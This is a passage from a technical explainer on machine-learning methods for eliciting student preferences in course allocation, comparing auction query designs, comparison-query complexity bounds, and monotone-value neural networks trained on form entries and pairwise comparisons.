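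MLHCA prevents this by first asking each bidder her value for the bundle she would have won if the auction had ended with the demand queries. In the example, bidder 1 would answer 400 and keep A. When Soumalias and colleagues left this question out in MRVM, efficiency fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch and took 20 more value queries to recover.

The table shows efficiency in the four domains without extra bids. BOCA (Bayesian optimisation-based combinatorial auction) is a later value-query design that also accounts for uncertainty in its models.

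| Mechanism | Questions per bidder | GSVM | LSVM | SRVM | MRVM | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 100 demand | 90.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% | 92.4% | Benchmark |
| MLCA | 100 value in GSVM, 500 elsewhere | 100% | 99.6% | – | 96.4% | Superseded in LSVM, but not in MRVM |
| BOCA | 100 value | – | 99.6% | 99.9% | 92.2% | Superseded |
| ML-CCA | 100 demand | 98.2% | 91.6% | 99.6% | 93.0% | Superseded |
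| MLHCA | 40 demand, 60 value | 100% | 99.96% | 100% | 95.2% | Best with 100 questions |

MLCA reached 96.4% in MRVM with 500 questions, while MLHCA reached 95.2% with 100. Later versions of MLCA that use neural networks are a fairer comparison because they also used 100 questions, and they reached only 91% to 92%. Neither the MLCA paper nor the MLHCA paper reports a result for MLHCA with 500 questions.

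MLHCA's advantage came from asking demand queries before value queries, as well as from using both kinds. When Soumalias and colleagues reversed the order, efficiency fell by as much as 5 points. Early in an auction, the models are too inaccurate to pick sensible bundles for value queries, so the program has to choose them at random, and most random bundles don't interest the bidder. A demand query lets the bidder point to bundles she might want. Once the models are reasonably good, an exact value for one promising bundle is more useful than another broad answer to a demand query.

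### What carries over to course allocation

MLCM appeared in 2022, after MLCA but before ML-CCA and MLHCA, and Sven Seuken is an author of all four papers. Like MLHCA, MLCM starts with broad information and then moves to narrower questions. The Course Match form is a set of value queries about single courses and pairs, so the comparisons need not start at random. MLHCA's results suggest that this order is sensible, but they don't show how much comparisons would add, because MLHCA doesn't use them.

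The percentages from the auction simulations don't apply to course allocation either, because they measure total value across bidders, which A-CEEI does not try to maximise. The value queries that produced the late gains also rely on a common unit of money to find allocations with a high total. The simulated bidders answered up to 100 questions each without a mistake, while real students will answer fewer and get some wrong.

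How well the auction models rank bundles is a closer guide for course allocation. Soumalias and colleagues tested this by training models of a large bidder in MRVM on 60 answers, then checking them on bundles that such bidders choose at various prices. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Models trained on demand queries alone scored 0.72 or 0.77, depending on the tuning. Models trained on 40 demand queries and 20 value queries scored 0.80, and models trained on value queries alone scored 0.62 or 0.64.

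Adding value queries improved the ranking only a little, but it cut the average error in the predicted values by at least half. More accurate values help an auction, but A-CEEI uses only the ranking. Among the other domains, the models trained only on demand queries ranked these bundles slightly better than the mixture did in LSVM, while the models trained only on value queries did best in GSVM and SRVM. So the best kind of question for learning a ranking depends on the preferences, though none of these tests included comparisons.

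A comparison question reveals less per answer than a value question. Ten accurate values are enough to rank ten schedules. Ranking them by comparisons alone takes at least 22 answers in the worst case, because ten schedules have 3,628,800 possible orders and 21 answers can distinguish only 2,097,152. However, students may not report accurate values, and a learned model can reduce the number of comparisons by ruling out unlikely orders from the start.

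A demand query yields a lot of information, but it is hard to answer. If a student picks the best of 10,000 schedules she can afford, her answer implies the results of 9,999 comparisons. But to be sure of her choice, she would have to consider all 10,000, which the form was meant to spare her. Searching for clearing prices with demand queries would also take many rounds, and every student would have to answer before the prices could change. With comparisons, each student can answer at her own pace.

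### How hard each question is to answer

The auction papers discuss the burden on bidders at length but do not measure it. Soumalias and colleagues say that MLHCA reduces "cognitive load", but their evidence is that it needs fewer questions. They acknowledge that little research has formally analysed which kind of question is harder.

The existing experiments are difficult to interpret. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people answering demand queries tended to consider only a few bundles they had picked in advance, with efficiency losses of 4% to 11%. Soumalias and colleagues reply that the participants in one of these studies had formulas for their values. With a formula, a participant can answer a value query by doing a calculation, but still has to search through every bundle to answer a demand query. Real bidders have no formula and may find it easier to choose at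 given prices than to value an unfamiliar bundle.

Students also have no formula for calculating a value, and no money in which to express one. Comparisons therefore seem the safest choice for them, although some students in the Wharton experiment contradicted themselves when a comparison was repeated. The table lists the trade-offs for a designer.

| Question | What an answer reveals | What the person has to do | Need for money | Where it fails |
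|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two bundles she prefers | Weigh two bundles against each other | None | Cannot support a total across people, and reveals little per answer |
| Value | A number for one bundle | Judge an amount on a scale | Needed to compare people, but not to rank one person's bundles | Unfamiliar bundles, and people who judge amounts badly |
| Demand | The bundle she likes best at the stated prices | Search all the bundles on offer | Real money in an auction, or tokens with a fixed budget | People who consider only a few bundles, and auctions where no price leads a bidder to choose the right bundle |

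## What comparisons alone can guarantee

The answer to a comparison question carries at most one bit of information, so a mechanism that uses only comparisons may need a huge number of answers. The number depends mostly on what the designer assumes about people's preferences.

### Counting the questions

Suppose a student wants to find the best of the 53,130 five-course schedules, and her opinion of one schedule reveals nothing about any other. Any schedule that hasn't lost a comparison could still be the best, and each comparison has only one loser, so she needs 53,129 comparisons.

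Ranking all the schedules takes far longer. There are 53,130! possible orders (the product of the whole numbers up to 53,130), and in the worst case each answer rules out at most half of those that remain, so she may need log₂(53,130!) answers, or about 757,000.

The values of schedules that share four courses are related. The simplest way to link them is to assume additivity, meaning that a schedule's value is the sum of its courses' values, with no complements or substitutes. If no courses clash, the student's best schedule is then her five favourite courses. A knockout tournament among 25 courses finds the favourite in 24 comparisons, and removing each winner and replaying its matches finds the next four in at most 16 more, for a total of at most 40 comparisons, against 53,129 without additivity.

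The student may not be able to afford her five favourite courses, so A-CEEI also needs her ranking of the schedules she can afford. A ranking of single courses doesn't determine this, even under additivity, but additivity greatly reduces the number of possible rankings. Each pair of schedules divides the possible course values into those that favour the first schedule and those that favour the second. A standard formula for counting the regions these divisions create shows that additive values allow fewer than 2^590 rankings of the schedules, compared with about 2^757,000 when preferences are unrestricted. Adding the Course Match form's pair adjustments raises the limit to about 2^7,000.

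If every answer halved the number of possible rankings, 590 answers would determine a student's whole ranking under additivity. Students won't answer that many questions, so a practical mechanism needs a rough estimate of a student's preferences before the first question and must leave most of the ranking unresolved.

### A limit on every kind of question

Richer questions don't remove the need for assumptions. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) studied auctions that try to maximise total value. With two bidders, an auctioneer can always get at least half the maximum by selling everything as one lot to whoever values it more. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any more than half can require the bidders to send as many bits as there are bundles containing exactly half the items, which is 155,117,520 bits for 30 items.

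An example with four items is enough to show why. Suppose bidder 1 values bundles of three or four items at 1 and bundles of fewer than two items at 0. Each of the six pairs can be worth either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of values. For each set, let bidder 2 value a bundle at 1 exactly when bidder 1 values the remaining items at 0, and at 0 otherwise. Every way of dividing the items between them then has a total value of 1.

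Suppose the auctioneer hears the same answers from two versions of bidder 1, each paired with its partner. The auctioneer would also hear those answers if the two versions swapped partners, and so would choose the same allocation in both swapped cases. In at least one of them a total of 2 is possible, so an auctioneer who guarantees more than half of the best possible total must choose an allocation worth 2. But that allocation is worth 0 in the other swapped case, where 1 was available, so the guarantee fails. Each of the 64 versions must therefore produce a different sequence of answers, which takes at least six bits.

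The bound holds even if everyone is honest, and it applies to any method of choosing questions, including a learned model. A comparison yields one bit, while a demand query about 30 items yields at most 30 bits, one for whether each item is in the chosen bundle. The auctioneer could therefore need more than five million demand queries.

The learning-based auctions came close to full efficiency with 100 questions per bidder because their simulated bidders had much more regular preferences than this. Nisan and Segal also show that some assumptions help more than others. If items are gross substitutes (roughly, raising one item's price never makes a bidder drop another item), the number of bits needed for an efficient allocation grows only polynomially with the number of items. If bidders only have diminishing returns, full efficiency can still take exponentially many bits, though a simple procedure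 guarantees half the maximum total value.

A-CEEI doesn't maximise total value, so the figure of 155 million bits doesn't apply to it. But Nisan and Segal also found that any procedure that identifies an efficient allocation must reveal prices that support it, and Segal extends this result beyond auctions. In Segal's version, the procedure must reveal a budget set for each person, meaning a set of alternatives in which the proposed one is her favourite. A-CEEI's prices and token budgets define such sets. Unless her preferences have some structure, a student must consider every other schedule in her set to confirm that the proposed one is the best.

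### Fair division by comparisons

Fairness is easier to guarantee than efficiency. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries*, introduced a model in which an algorithm divides m items among n people and can only ask someone which of two bundles she prefers. They assumed additive preferences and considered three standards of fairness.

- **Envy-freeness up to one item (EF1).** This is the current name for Budish's "envy bounded by a single good", in which removing one item from the envied bundle would end the envy.
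- **Proportionality up to one item (PROP1).** Each person would have at least 1/n of the total value, by her own reckoning, if she received one more item.
- **Maximin share (MMS).** Each person imagines dividing all the items into n bundles and being left with the worst one. Her maximin share is the most she could secure this way, and an MMS allocation gives everyone at least that much.

Suppose again that a person values a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock at 52, 40, 5 and 3, and is sharing them with one other person. Her maximin share is 48, which she secures by putting the big diamond in one bundle and everything else in the other. If she gets only the two rocks, worth 8, the allocation fails EF1, as it did in Budish's example. But it passes PROP1, because adding the big diamond would bring her to 60, more than half of the total. Bu and colleagues therefore combine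 PROP1 with a guarantee of at least half of each person's maximin share. Here that is 24, so she could not be given only the two rocks.

For two people, the old method of cut and choose finds an EF1 allocation. The algorithm puts the items in a line and uses binary search to find where to cut it. It asks the first person whether she prefers the items to the left or the right of the middle item, moves towards the side she prefers, and repeats. This finds the last item g for which she values the items before it less than the items after it, and the algorithm cuts the line just after g. The second person then chooses a side and has no envy. If the first person gets the right side, removing g from the left side ends any envy she has. If she gets the left side, removing the first item on the right does the same, because she values everything before that item at least as much as everything after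 it.

Each question halves the part of the line where the cut could be, so 1,400 items take about 11 questions, and doubling the number of items adds one more. The number of questions for m items grows with log m, and Bu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better, even for two people.

Comparisons can be used to find a fair allocation, but they can't always confirm that a given one is fair. Suppose three people all value three items at 0, x and 1, where x is between 0 and 1. The middle item is worth at least a third of the total only if x is at least ½. But every comparison has the same answer whatever x is, so comparisons can't determine whether the item is worth that much. Checking whether an allocation is EF1 can also be hard. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* shows that, for two people, it can take a number of comparisons proportional to m. Yamagata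 and Sumita (2026) report in *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* that checking can be impossible if people may answer either way when they are indifferent. Their algorithm avoids this problem by naming, along with each bundle, an item whose removal would end everyone's envy of that bundle.

EF1 also allows allocations that everyone would exchange for another. Suppose Ann values A and C at 5 each and B and D at 4 each, while Ben values B and D at 5 each and A and C at 4 each. If Ann gets B and D and Ben gets A and C, each has a bundle worth 8 and envies one worth 10. The allocation is EF1 because removing one item from the envied bundle reduces its value to 5, but if Ann and Ben swapped bundles, each would have 10 instead of 8.

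### More people

With more than two people, an adjustment that satisfies one person can upset several others. Bu and colleagues showed how to find an EF1 allocation for up to three people with a number of comparisons proportional to log m, but the case of four people remained open until November 2026. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* then showed that on the order of n⁸ log m comparisons are enough for any fixed number of people n. For fixed n, this matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

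The proof is easiest to follow for chores, which are items that people want to avoid.

1. The algorithm sets aside any chore that is a large part of the total for someone. The number it sets aside depends on n but not on m.
2. It divides the rest into n − 1 bundles that everyone considers fairly balanced. An nth bundle starts empty, so everyone would like to have it.
3. It moves chores from the ends of the n − 1 bundles into the nth until nobody likes the nth best. A theorem from topology guarantees that, for some choice of cuts near this turning point, whoever takes the nth bundle, the others can each take a different remaining bundle without breaking EF1.
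4. It searches for those cuts. Once the algorithm fixes one bundle as a reference, moving the cut in that bundle can only move the other cuts in the same direction. Each round of questions can therefore rule out at least a quarter of the remaining combinations.
5. It puts the large chores back one at a time, swapping bundles where necessary to preserve EF1.

The factor n⁸ comes from the first two steps, while the search needs only about n⁵ log n log m comparisons. Suppose a class of 100 students has 500 items to share. Then n⁸ is 10¹⁶ and log₂ m is about 9, so the bound is roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, or 900 trillion per student. The true number could be far smaller, since the bound is only an upper limit and leaves out a constant. But the method clearly isn't designed for a class this size. For 100 people, a chore counts as small in step 2 only if it is less than one part in 160 billion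 of what remains. With 500 chores, some chore always exceeds that limit, so the algorithm never reaches the search.

Older methods do better here. Under additivity, people can rank the items and take turns picking, which always gives an EF1 allocation. Ranking 500 items takes fewer than 4,000 comparisons per person. Another method is to hand out the items one at a time, each to someone nobody envies. If everyone is envied, there must be a circle of people who each envy the next, and giving each of them the next person's bundle makes them all better off. This takes more comparisons but doesn't need additivity, only that an extra item never makes a bundle worse.

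The table compares the bounds for 100 people and 500 items. It ignores constant factors, so only large differences mean anything.

| Guarantee and method | Preferences | Comparisons | 100 people, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1, ranking and taking turns | Additive | nm log m | 450,000 |
| EF1, passing bundles round circles | Extra items never hurt | n²m | 5 million |
| EF1, 2026 algorithm | Additive | n⁸ log m | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
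| PROP1 and half of MMS, 2024 | Additive | n⁴ log m | 900 million |
| PROP1 and half of MMS, 2026 | Additive | n³ log m | 9 million |
| EF1, everyone has the same preferences, 2026 | Extra items never hurt | n log n log(m/n) | 1,500 |

The last two rows are from Yamagata and Sumita. The final one allows complements and needs very few questions, but it assumes that every student wants the same things, so it has little use in course allocation.

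The new EF1 algorithm is useful mainly when a few people are dividing an enormous number of items. *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (2026) reports that groups on Spliddit, a website that divides goods fairly, average about three people, and the largest on record had ten. Ten siblings once used the site to divide about 1,400 inherited goods. Even for them, the n⁸ bound is about a billion comparisons, while each sibling could rank all the goods with about 13,000.

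There has been similar progress on maximin shares. Even with full numerical values, some cases with three people have no allocation that gives everyone her maximin share, and the best guarantee that holds for any number of people is 7/9 of it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* that the achievable fraction approaches 1 as the number of people grows. Their algorithm can work from comparisons alone, using on the order of n² log m/ε + n⁸/ε⁶ of them to give everyone at least 1 − ε of her maximin share. Feige and Grinberg independently proved the result for goods at the same time.

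A school could not use this guarantee either, because the fraction approaches 1 extremely slowly. The proof limits the shortfall to a constant times (log log n / log n)^(1/8). Even if that constant were 1, this limit would allow a shortfall of up to 87% of the maximin share for 100 people and 81% for a million.

Course allocation also violates the assumptions behind most of these results. Courses can be complements, a course has many identical seats of which a student wants only one, and nobody can take more than a few courses. The algorithms rely on every answer being correct. In a binary search, one wrong answer can make the algorithm permanently discard the correct half of the line.

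### Predicting one comparison from others

MLCM has weaker guarantees so that it can allow complements and use only a few questions. Its fairness is approximate and depends on how well each student's model predicts her preferences. The theory of learning from comparisons gives some idea of when a model can predict them well.

Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a program that is given a person's comparisons of random bundles and must then predict her choice between two new random bundles. Their main algorithm has four steps.

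1. It picks some of the bundles as landmarks and uses comparisons to rank them.
2. It compares the other bundles with the landmarks.
3. For each pair of landmarks, it looks for a weight for each item and a threshold that separate the bundles below the lower landmark from those above the higher one.
4. To compare two new bundles, it looks for a successful rule that puts them on opposite sides of its threshold.

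If preferences are additive, the algorithm can predict nearly all comparisons, however close, from a number of sample bundles that grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, n. If groups of up to k items can interact, it needs more answers, because the number of sample bundles grows roughly as n^k. For 25 courses, n^k is 625 for pairs, as on the Course Match form, and 15,625 for groups of three.

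Assuming only diminishing returns gives a much weaker guarantee. With n items, the algorithm predicts reliably only when one bundle is worth at least √n times as much as the other. For 25 courses, that is a factor of five. In the Wharton experiment, the median contradiction involved a gap of about 13%. Balcan and colleagues proved that no algorithm using a reasonable number of samples can reduce the factor much below the cube root of n. They knew of no way to beat √n even with exact values, so asking for numbers wouldn't obviously help. But the factor falls towards 1 as preferences get closer to additive.

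Even in the additive case, the bound requires about 25,000 sample bundles, before constants and logarithmic factors, to get at most 10% of predictions wrong for 25 courses. This bound covers the worst case, with bundles drawn at random, and choosing the questions can reduce the number a lot. Balcan and colleagues cite work by Jamieson and Nowak on ranking N objects described by d numbers each, where people prefer objects closer to some ideal point. An algorithm that chooses its comparisons needs about d log N of them on average, which is around 400 for d = 25 and N = 53,130, again ignoring constants.

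Predicting random comparisons well is also the wrong target for course allocation. Only about one random pair in 285,000 consists of two schedules from a student's top hundred. A model could get all of those pairs wrong and still score almost perfectly, but A-CEEI may have to choose between those schedules.

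## Training a model on form entries and comparisons

MLCM trains a separate model for each student to predict which schedules she likes best, using her imperfect form entries and perhaps ten comparisons. Soumalias and colleagues also considered training a single model on the whole class's answers, which could exploit similarities between students. They decided against it because a student could then influence the predictions for her classmates and might be able to manipulate the result. Students would also have a reason to answer last, after other students' answers had improved the model.

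They set four requirements for the type of model.

1. It must learn from a small number of answers.
2. It must be able to express complements and substitutes.
3. It must accept both the numbers on the form and the rankings from comparisons.
4. A computer must be able to find the affordable schedule with the highest predicted utility quickly, because the search for prices repeats this calculation for every student at every set of prices it tries.

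They chose the monotone-value neural network (MVNN), which Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues had designed for combinatorial assignment and tested in simulated auctions (*Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, 2021).

### Inside the network

The model's input is a list with one number per course, 1 if the course is in the schedule and 0 if not. With four courses, a schedule with Courses 1 and 3 is (1, 0, 1, 0).

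The network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and adds a fixed number called a bias. It then passes the total, z, through an activation function:

φ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)).

The output is 0 when z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is above 1. The first layer takes the list of courses, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The last step multiplies the final layer's outputs by another set of weights and adds the products to give the predicted utility.

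An MVNN differs from an ordinary network in its activation function and in allowing no negative weights or positive biases.

Because no weight is negative, the network is monotone, meaning that an extra course never lowers the prediction. Adding a course changes one input from 0 to 1, which can't lower any neuron's total in the first layer. Since φ never falls when its input rises, no output of that layer falls either. The same argument applies to every later layer and to the final sum.

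The rule about biases gives the empty schedule a value of zero. When every input is 0, each neuron in the first layer has only its bias, which is zero or negative, so its output is 0. Each later layer then receives only zeros and outputs zeros for the same reason.

The ceiling in φ lets an MVNN predict that two courses are substitutes, meaning that they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Once a neuron has reached 1, adding another course does not increase its output. The most common activation function, ReLU, is max(0, z), which has no ceiling, so an MVNN that used it could never predict substitutes.

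### A network for five courses

The student in the earlier example scored Courses A to E at 100, 60, 80, 50 and 30. Taken together, A and B were worth 40 more than the sum of their scores, and C and D were worth 50 less. She also wanted a bonus of 90 for taking A, C and E together, which the form had no field for. A network with one layer of six neurons can represent all of these preferences. In the table, A is 1 if Course A is in the schedule and 0 if it isn't.

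| Neuron | Total before activation | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A | 100 |
| B alone | B | 60 |
| E alone | E | 30 |
| A with B | A + B − 1 | 40 |
| C or D | C + 0.625 × D | 80 |
| A, C and E | A + C + E − 2 | 90 |

The fourth neuron stays at 0 until the schedule contains both A and B. The fifth gives 80 for C and 0.625 × 80 = 50 for D. With both courses its total is 1.625, which φ cuts to 1, so the pair is worth 80, as it should be. The last neuron is 0 for any two of its three courses and 1 for all three. The network's prediction for all five courses is therefore

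100 + 60 + 30 + 40 + 80 + 90 = 400,

while the form's total was 310.

Weissteiner and colleagues proved that a large enough MVNN can represent any monotone utility function exactly if the empty bundle is worth zero. In their proof, they list all the bundles from least to most valuable. For each place in the list, a neuron switches on if the student's bundle isn't contained in any bundle up to that place. The neuron's final weight is the increase in value to the next bundle on the list, so the weights of the neurons that are on add up to the value of the student's bundle.

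That network needs two hidden layers (layers between the input and the final sum), each with one neuron for every bundle except one. For 25 courses, that is 33,554,431 neurons per layer. Matching a limited number of answers takes far fewer neurons, since two layers of 100 neurons can always fit 100 consistent values exactly.

After testing several sizes, Soumalias and colleagues chose one hidden layer of 20 neurons, which the theorem doesn't cover. Some monotone preferences are impossible for a single hidden layer of any width to represent. Suppose a student needs one of A and B and also one of C and D for a project, and has no other use for the courses. The network must predict zero for A with B and for C with D. If a neuron stays off for both of these pairs, its weights for the four courses add up to no more than twice its threshold, so it can't be on both for A with C and for B with D.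 Different neurons must therefore produce the values of A with C and B with D. All of these neurons are on when the student takes all four courses, so the network predicts at least twice the value of one of these pairs, when it should predict the same value.

This probably matters little in practice. With 25 courses, the smaller network already has 540 adjustable weights and biases, far more than the number of comparisons a student will answer. The greater danger is that many different networks fit her answers equally well but make different predictions about her other preferences.

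The sign rules help by excluding many of those networks. Weissteiner and colleagues compared MVNNs with ordinary networks in the four simulated spectrum auctions, training both on reported values for random bundles. In MRVM, the largest auction, Kendall's tau after 100 values was 0.73 to 0.79 for MVNNs, depending on the type of bidder, and 0.55 to 0.58 for ordinary networks. With only ten values, MVNNs ranked bundles better for nine of the 11 types of bidder across the four auctions. These tests used error-free values and no comparisons, so they support choosing MVNNs but don't show how accurate MVNNs are for students.

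### When an extra course does harm

Soumalias and colleagues justify the monotonicity assumption by students' right to drop courses. A fifth course can make a good schedule of four unmanageable, but Course Match schools let students give up unwanted courses around the start of term. A student who receives an unwelcome extra course can drop it, so she is no worse off than without it. Economists call this free disposal.

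Suppose the student had entered −100 for C and D instead of −50. The form would value the pair at 80 + 50 − 100 = 30, less than the 80 for C alone. An MVNN that predicts 80 for C must predict at least 80 for the pair. If she can drop D without penalty, 80 is the right value for the pair, because she will drop D and keep C.

The argument is weaker when dropping a course leaves the student worse off. She will have spent tokens on D and used one of her five places, and by the time she drops it, the course she would have taken instead may be full. A good model limits this problem by predicting that D adds nothing to C, which makes almost any other course look like a better use of the place. But the assumption would be wrong at a school that charged for dropping courses or didn't allow it.

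Monotonicity also fails for some of the simulated students. One whom Soumalias and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper values Course 20 at 117.96 and Course 25 at 54.02, but taking both reduces their combined value by 40%. The pair is then worth

0.6 × (117.96 + 54.02) = 103.19,

which is less than Course 20 alone. No MVNN can match her preferences exactly, however many questions she answers. For cases like this, Weissteiner and colleagues suggest a softer version that penalises negative weights but doesn't forbid them, so that strong evidence can still lower the prediction.

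### Turning the form into training examples

Before training, MLCM converts the form into a list of schedules with values. Soumalias and colleagues use three types.

- **Single courses and pairs.** The program includes each course the student scored, and each pair for which she entered an adjustment as well as both scores. In the example, A is worth 100 and A with B is worth 200. These are the most reliable values, because there is no missing entry that could change them.
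- **Five scored courses.** The value is the form's usual total, such as 310 for A to E. It may be wrong if the student left out an adjustment or wanted something the form can't express. But students receive schedules of about five courses, and most of the types of model that the researchers tried made much worse predictions without these examples.
- **Five courses with at least one blank.** The program guesses a score for each blank and then adds up the total as before.

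The guess for a blank is

(1 − p) × (l + h) / 2,

where p is the probability that the student really gives the course no value, and l and h are the lowest and highest scores she might have given it otherwise. In the simulations, p and l are zero and h is her lowest score above zero, so every blank gets half of her lowest score. If the student left Course G blank, it would get 15, because her lowest score is 30. Replacing D with G in the full schedule would then give a total of 325, whereas Course Match would count G as zero and give 310.

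This correction is sensible if a student forgot G, but bad if she left it blank because she didn't want it. Setting p to zero assumes that every blank is an oversight. That is true in the simulation, where students leave courses blank only because they forget them, starting with those they value least. In the Wharton experiment, some blanks were surely deliberate, so a school would need its own estimate of p, and perhaps a box for courses that a student definitely doesn't want.

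### Fitting the form loosely

Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In the first stage, the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted value and the value from the form, plus a penalty on the squares of the weights and biases. This penalty, a form of regularisation, discourages the large weights the network would need to fit every quirk of the data, so the network is less likely to copy the student's mistakes.

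The second stage continues from the same weights but uses only the comparisons, with a much weaker penalty. This is meant to give less reliable evidence less influence. Soumalias and colleagues cite research suggesting that comparisons take less mental effort than scores and so contain fewer errors. In the tuned version, the first stage runs through the form data 100 times with a penalty of 0.001, and the second runs through the comparisons ten times with no penalty.

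The method adapts one that D. Sculley published in 2010, which switches at random between training on numbers and training on rankings. MLHCA, an auction mechanism by Soumalias and colleagues, also trains MVNNs in two stages, but it returns to the demand answers on every pass. In MLCM, the second stage's loss doesn't use the form entries. They still affect the final model only because the second stage starts from the weights that the first produced and stops after ten passes.

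A model trained only on the form entries ranks schedules poorly. In the 2025 simulations, it put about 63% of pairs in the right order across all the schedules tested (Kendall's tau of 0.27). Among the tenth of schedules that the student liked best, it ordered about 56% of pairs correctly (tau of 0.12), little better than the 50% expected by chance. This leaves many errors for the comparisons to correct, especially among these top schedules, which matter most.

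### Learning from a comparison

A comparison has no number for the model to match, so MLCM converts the predicted utilities into a probability. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a student prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Suppose the predictions, after scaling, are 1.2 for Schedule A and 1.0 for Schedule B. Then

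P = 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) = 0.55,

so the model gives A only a slight advantage. The scaling matters. If the program used raw scores of 120 and 100, the difference would be 20, and the formula would treat A's victory as practically certain.

The loss for the second stage is the cross-entropy. If y is 1 when the student chooses A and 0 when she chooses B, it is

loss = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P).

In the example, the loss is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 if she chooses A and −ln 0.45 = 0.798 if she chooses B. Training then adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the two predictions if she chose A, or narrow it if she chose B. The gradient of the loss with respect to this gap is equal in size to the error in the probability, which is 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. If the model had given A a 90% probability, these values would be 0.1 and 0.9, so a surprising answer changes the weights much more than an expected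 one.

Soumalias and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple additive model. A student's true values for Courses 1 and 2 are 85 and 70, but she enters 75 and 77 on the form. She then says she prefers Courses 1 and 4 to Courses 2 and 4. Retraining raises the model's value for Course 1 to 80 and lowers its value for Course 2 to 72. The model now also correctly ranks Courses 1 and 3 above Courses 2 and 3, although she never compared those two schedules.

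When the answers are consistent, widening the gap in predicted utility between the preferred and rejected options always reduces the cross-entropy loss, from 0.598 at a gap of 0.2 to 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. With no penalty on the weights, long training would keep widening the gaps for answers that the model already predicts correctly, which could distort its other predictions. Stopping after ten passes prevents this and so partly substitutes for a penalty.

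### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two utilities, so comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the utility of every schedule. Such a constant doesn't affect the allocation. If the best affordable schedule is worth 310 and the next best 300, adding 50 makes them 360 and 350, and the student receives the same schedule. This holds for any prices and budget, as Soumalias and colleagues note when explaining why they evaluate their models with an error measure that ignores such a constant.

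However, adding 20 to the model's value for every course can matter. Every five-course schedule gains 100, so comparisons between five-course schedules can't reveal the error. But a four-course schedule gains only 80. If the student prefers four courses she loves to five she merely likes, the extra 20 points could make the model rank the five-course schedule higher. The form's values for single courses and pairs help reveal the error because they give some information about how much each course is worth on its own. A comparison between schedules of different sizes would also help.

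### Finding the best affordable schedule

After training a model, MLCM must find the permitted schedule with the highest predicted utility within the student's budget. With 25 courses, a computer could try all 68,405 schedules. With 350 courses, there are about 42.5 billion combinations of five, before removing timetable clashes, and the price search would have to go through them repeatedly.

MLCM therefore represents the problem as a mixed-integer program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. Solvers for such programs can discard large groups of combinations at once by proving that none can beat the best solution found so far.

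Most of the constraints are simple. Each course has a variable that is 1 if the course is in the schedule and 0 if not. The prices of the chosen courses must add up to no more than the budget, at most one course can occupy each time slot, and the variable for any course the student isn't eligible for must be 0.

The difficulty is φ, which isn't linear. But it consists of three straight pieces, and two yes-or-no variables, y and m, are enough to select the right one. For a neuron with total z, the program first calculates r = max(0, z):

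r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ z + L × y, r ≤ L × (1 − y).

It then calculates the output s = min(1, r):

s ≤ 1, s ≤ r, s ≥ r − L × m, s ≥ 1 − L × (1 − m).

L is a number large enough that a constraint has no effect when its yes-or-no variable switches it off. For example, when the schedule contains both courses, the neuron for C or D has z = 1.625. Setting y to 1 would require r to be both at least 1.625 and at most 0, so y must be 0, which makes r equal to 1.625. Setting m to 0 would require s to be at least 1.625 and at most 1, so m must be 1 and s must equal 1, which is the correct output.

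With 20 neurons, this adds 40 yes-or-no variables to the 25 for the courses. Monotonicity makes the program easier to solve. A neuron's total is smallest for the empty schedule and largest when every course is included, so quickly calculating those two totals shows how large L has to be, and a small L lets the solver rule out combinations sooner. In tests by Weissteiner and colleagues, the solver finished programs for MVNNs faster than programs for ordinary ReLU networks of the same size, even though the MVNN programs had twice as many yes-or-no variables for their neurons.

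Soumalias and colleagues found that the search for one student's best schedule became about five times slower when the number of courses rose from 25 to 350. The search took up to 4.2 times as long as the equivalent search with the Course Match form, but only 1.5 times as long with 350 courses. At that size, retraining the model and finding the next question still took less than half a second. They used 20 neurons for every catalogue size because they assumed that a longer catalogue doesn't make a student's preferences much more complicated.

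### Gaussian processes and additive models

Much of the earlier work on learning from comparisons uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how closely the utilities of similar schedules are related, then estimates each schedule's utility and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty helps in deciding what to ask. But Soumalias and colleagues reject Gaussian processes because they work badly with so many inputs, and because finding the best schedule under one becomes very hard when each course must be either in or out. The usual method of choosing questions with them also calculates the benefit of every possible comparison, and the 53,130 five-course schedules form about 1.4 billion pairs.

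Another tradition, multi-attribute utility theory, describes an item such as a car by its price, colour and horsepower, and adds up a person's values for these attributes. A schedule could fit this framework with each course as an attribute. Soumalias and colleagues object that the methods for learning such models work well with five to ten attributes but not with hundreds, and that purely additive values leave out complements and substitutes. Adding a term for every pair of courses would account for complements and substitutes, but it would make the scaling problem much worse.

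The strength of that last objection depends on the size of the school. For 25 courses, a model with a value for every course and every pair has 325 adjustable numbers, fewer than the MVNN's 540. For 350 courses, it has 61,425, while the MVNN has 7,040. A pairwise model would therefore be a reasonable choice for a small programme, though, like the Course Match form, it couldn't represent a bonus for taking three courses together.

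### Measuring the model's uncertainty

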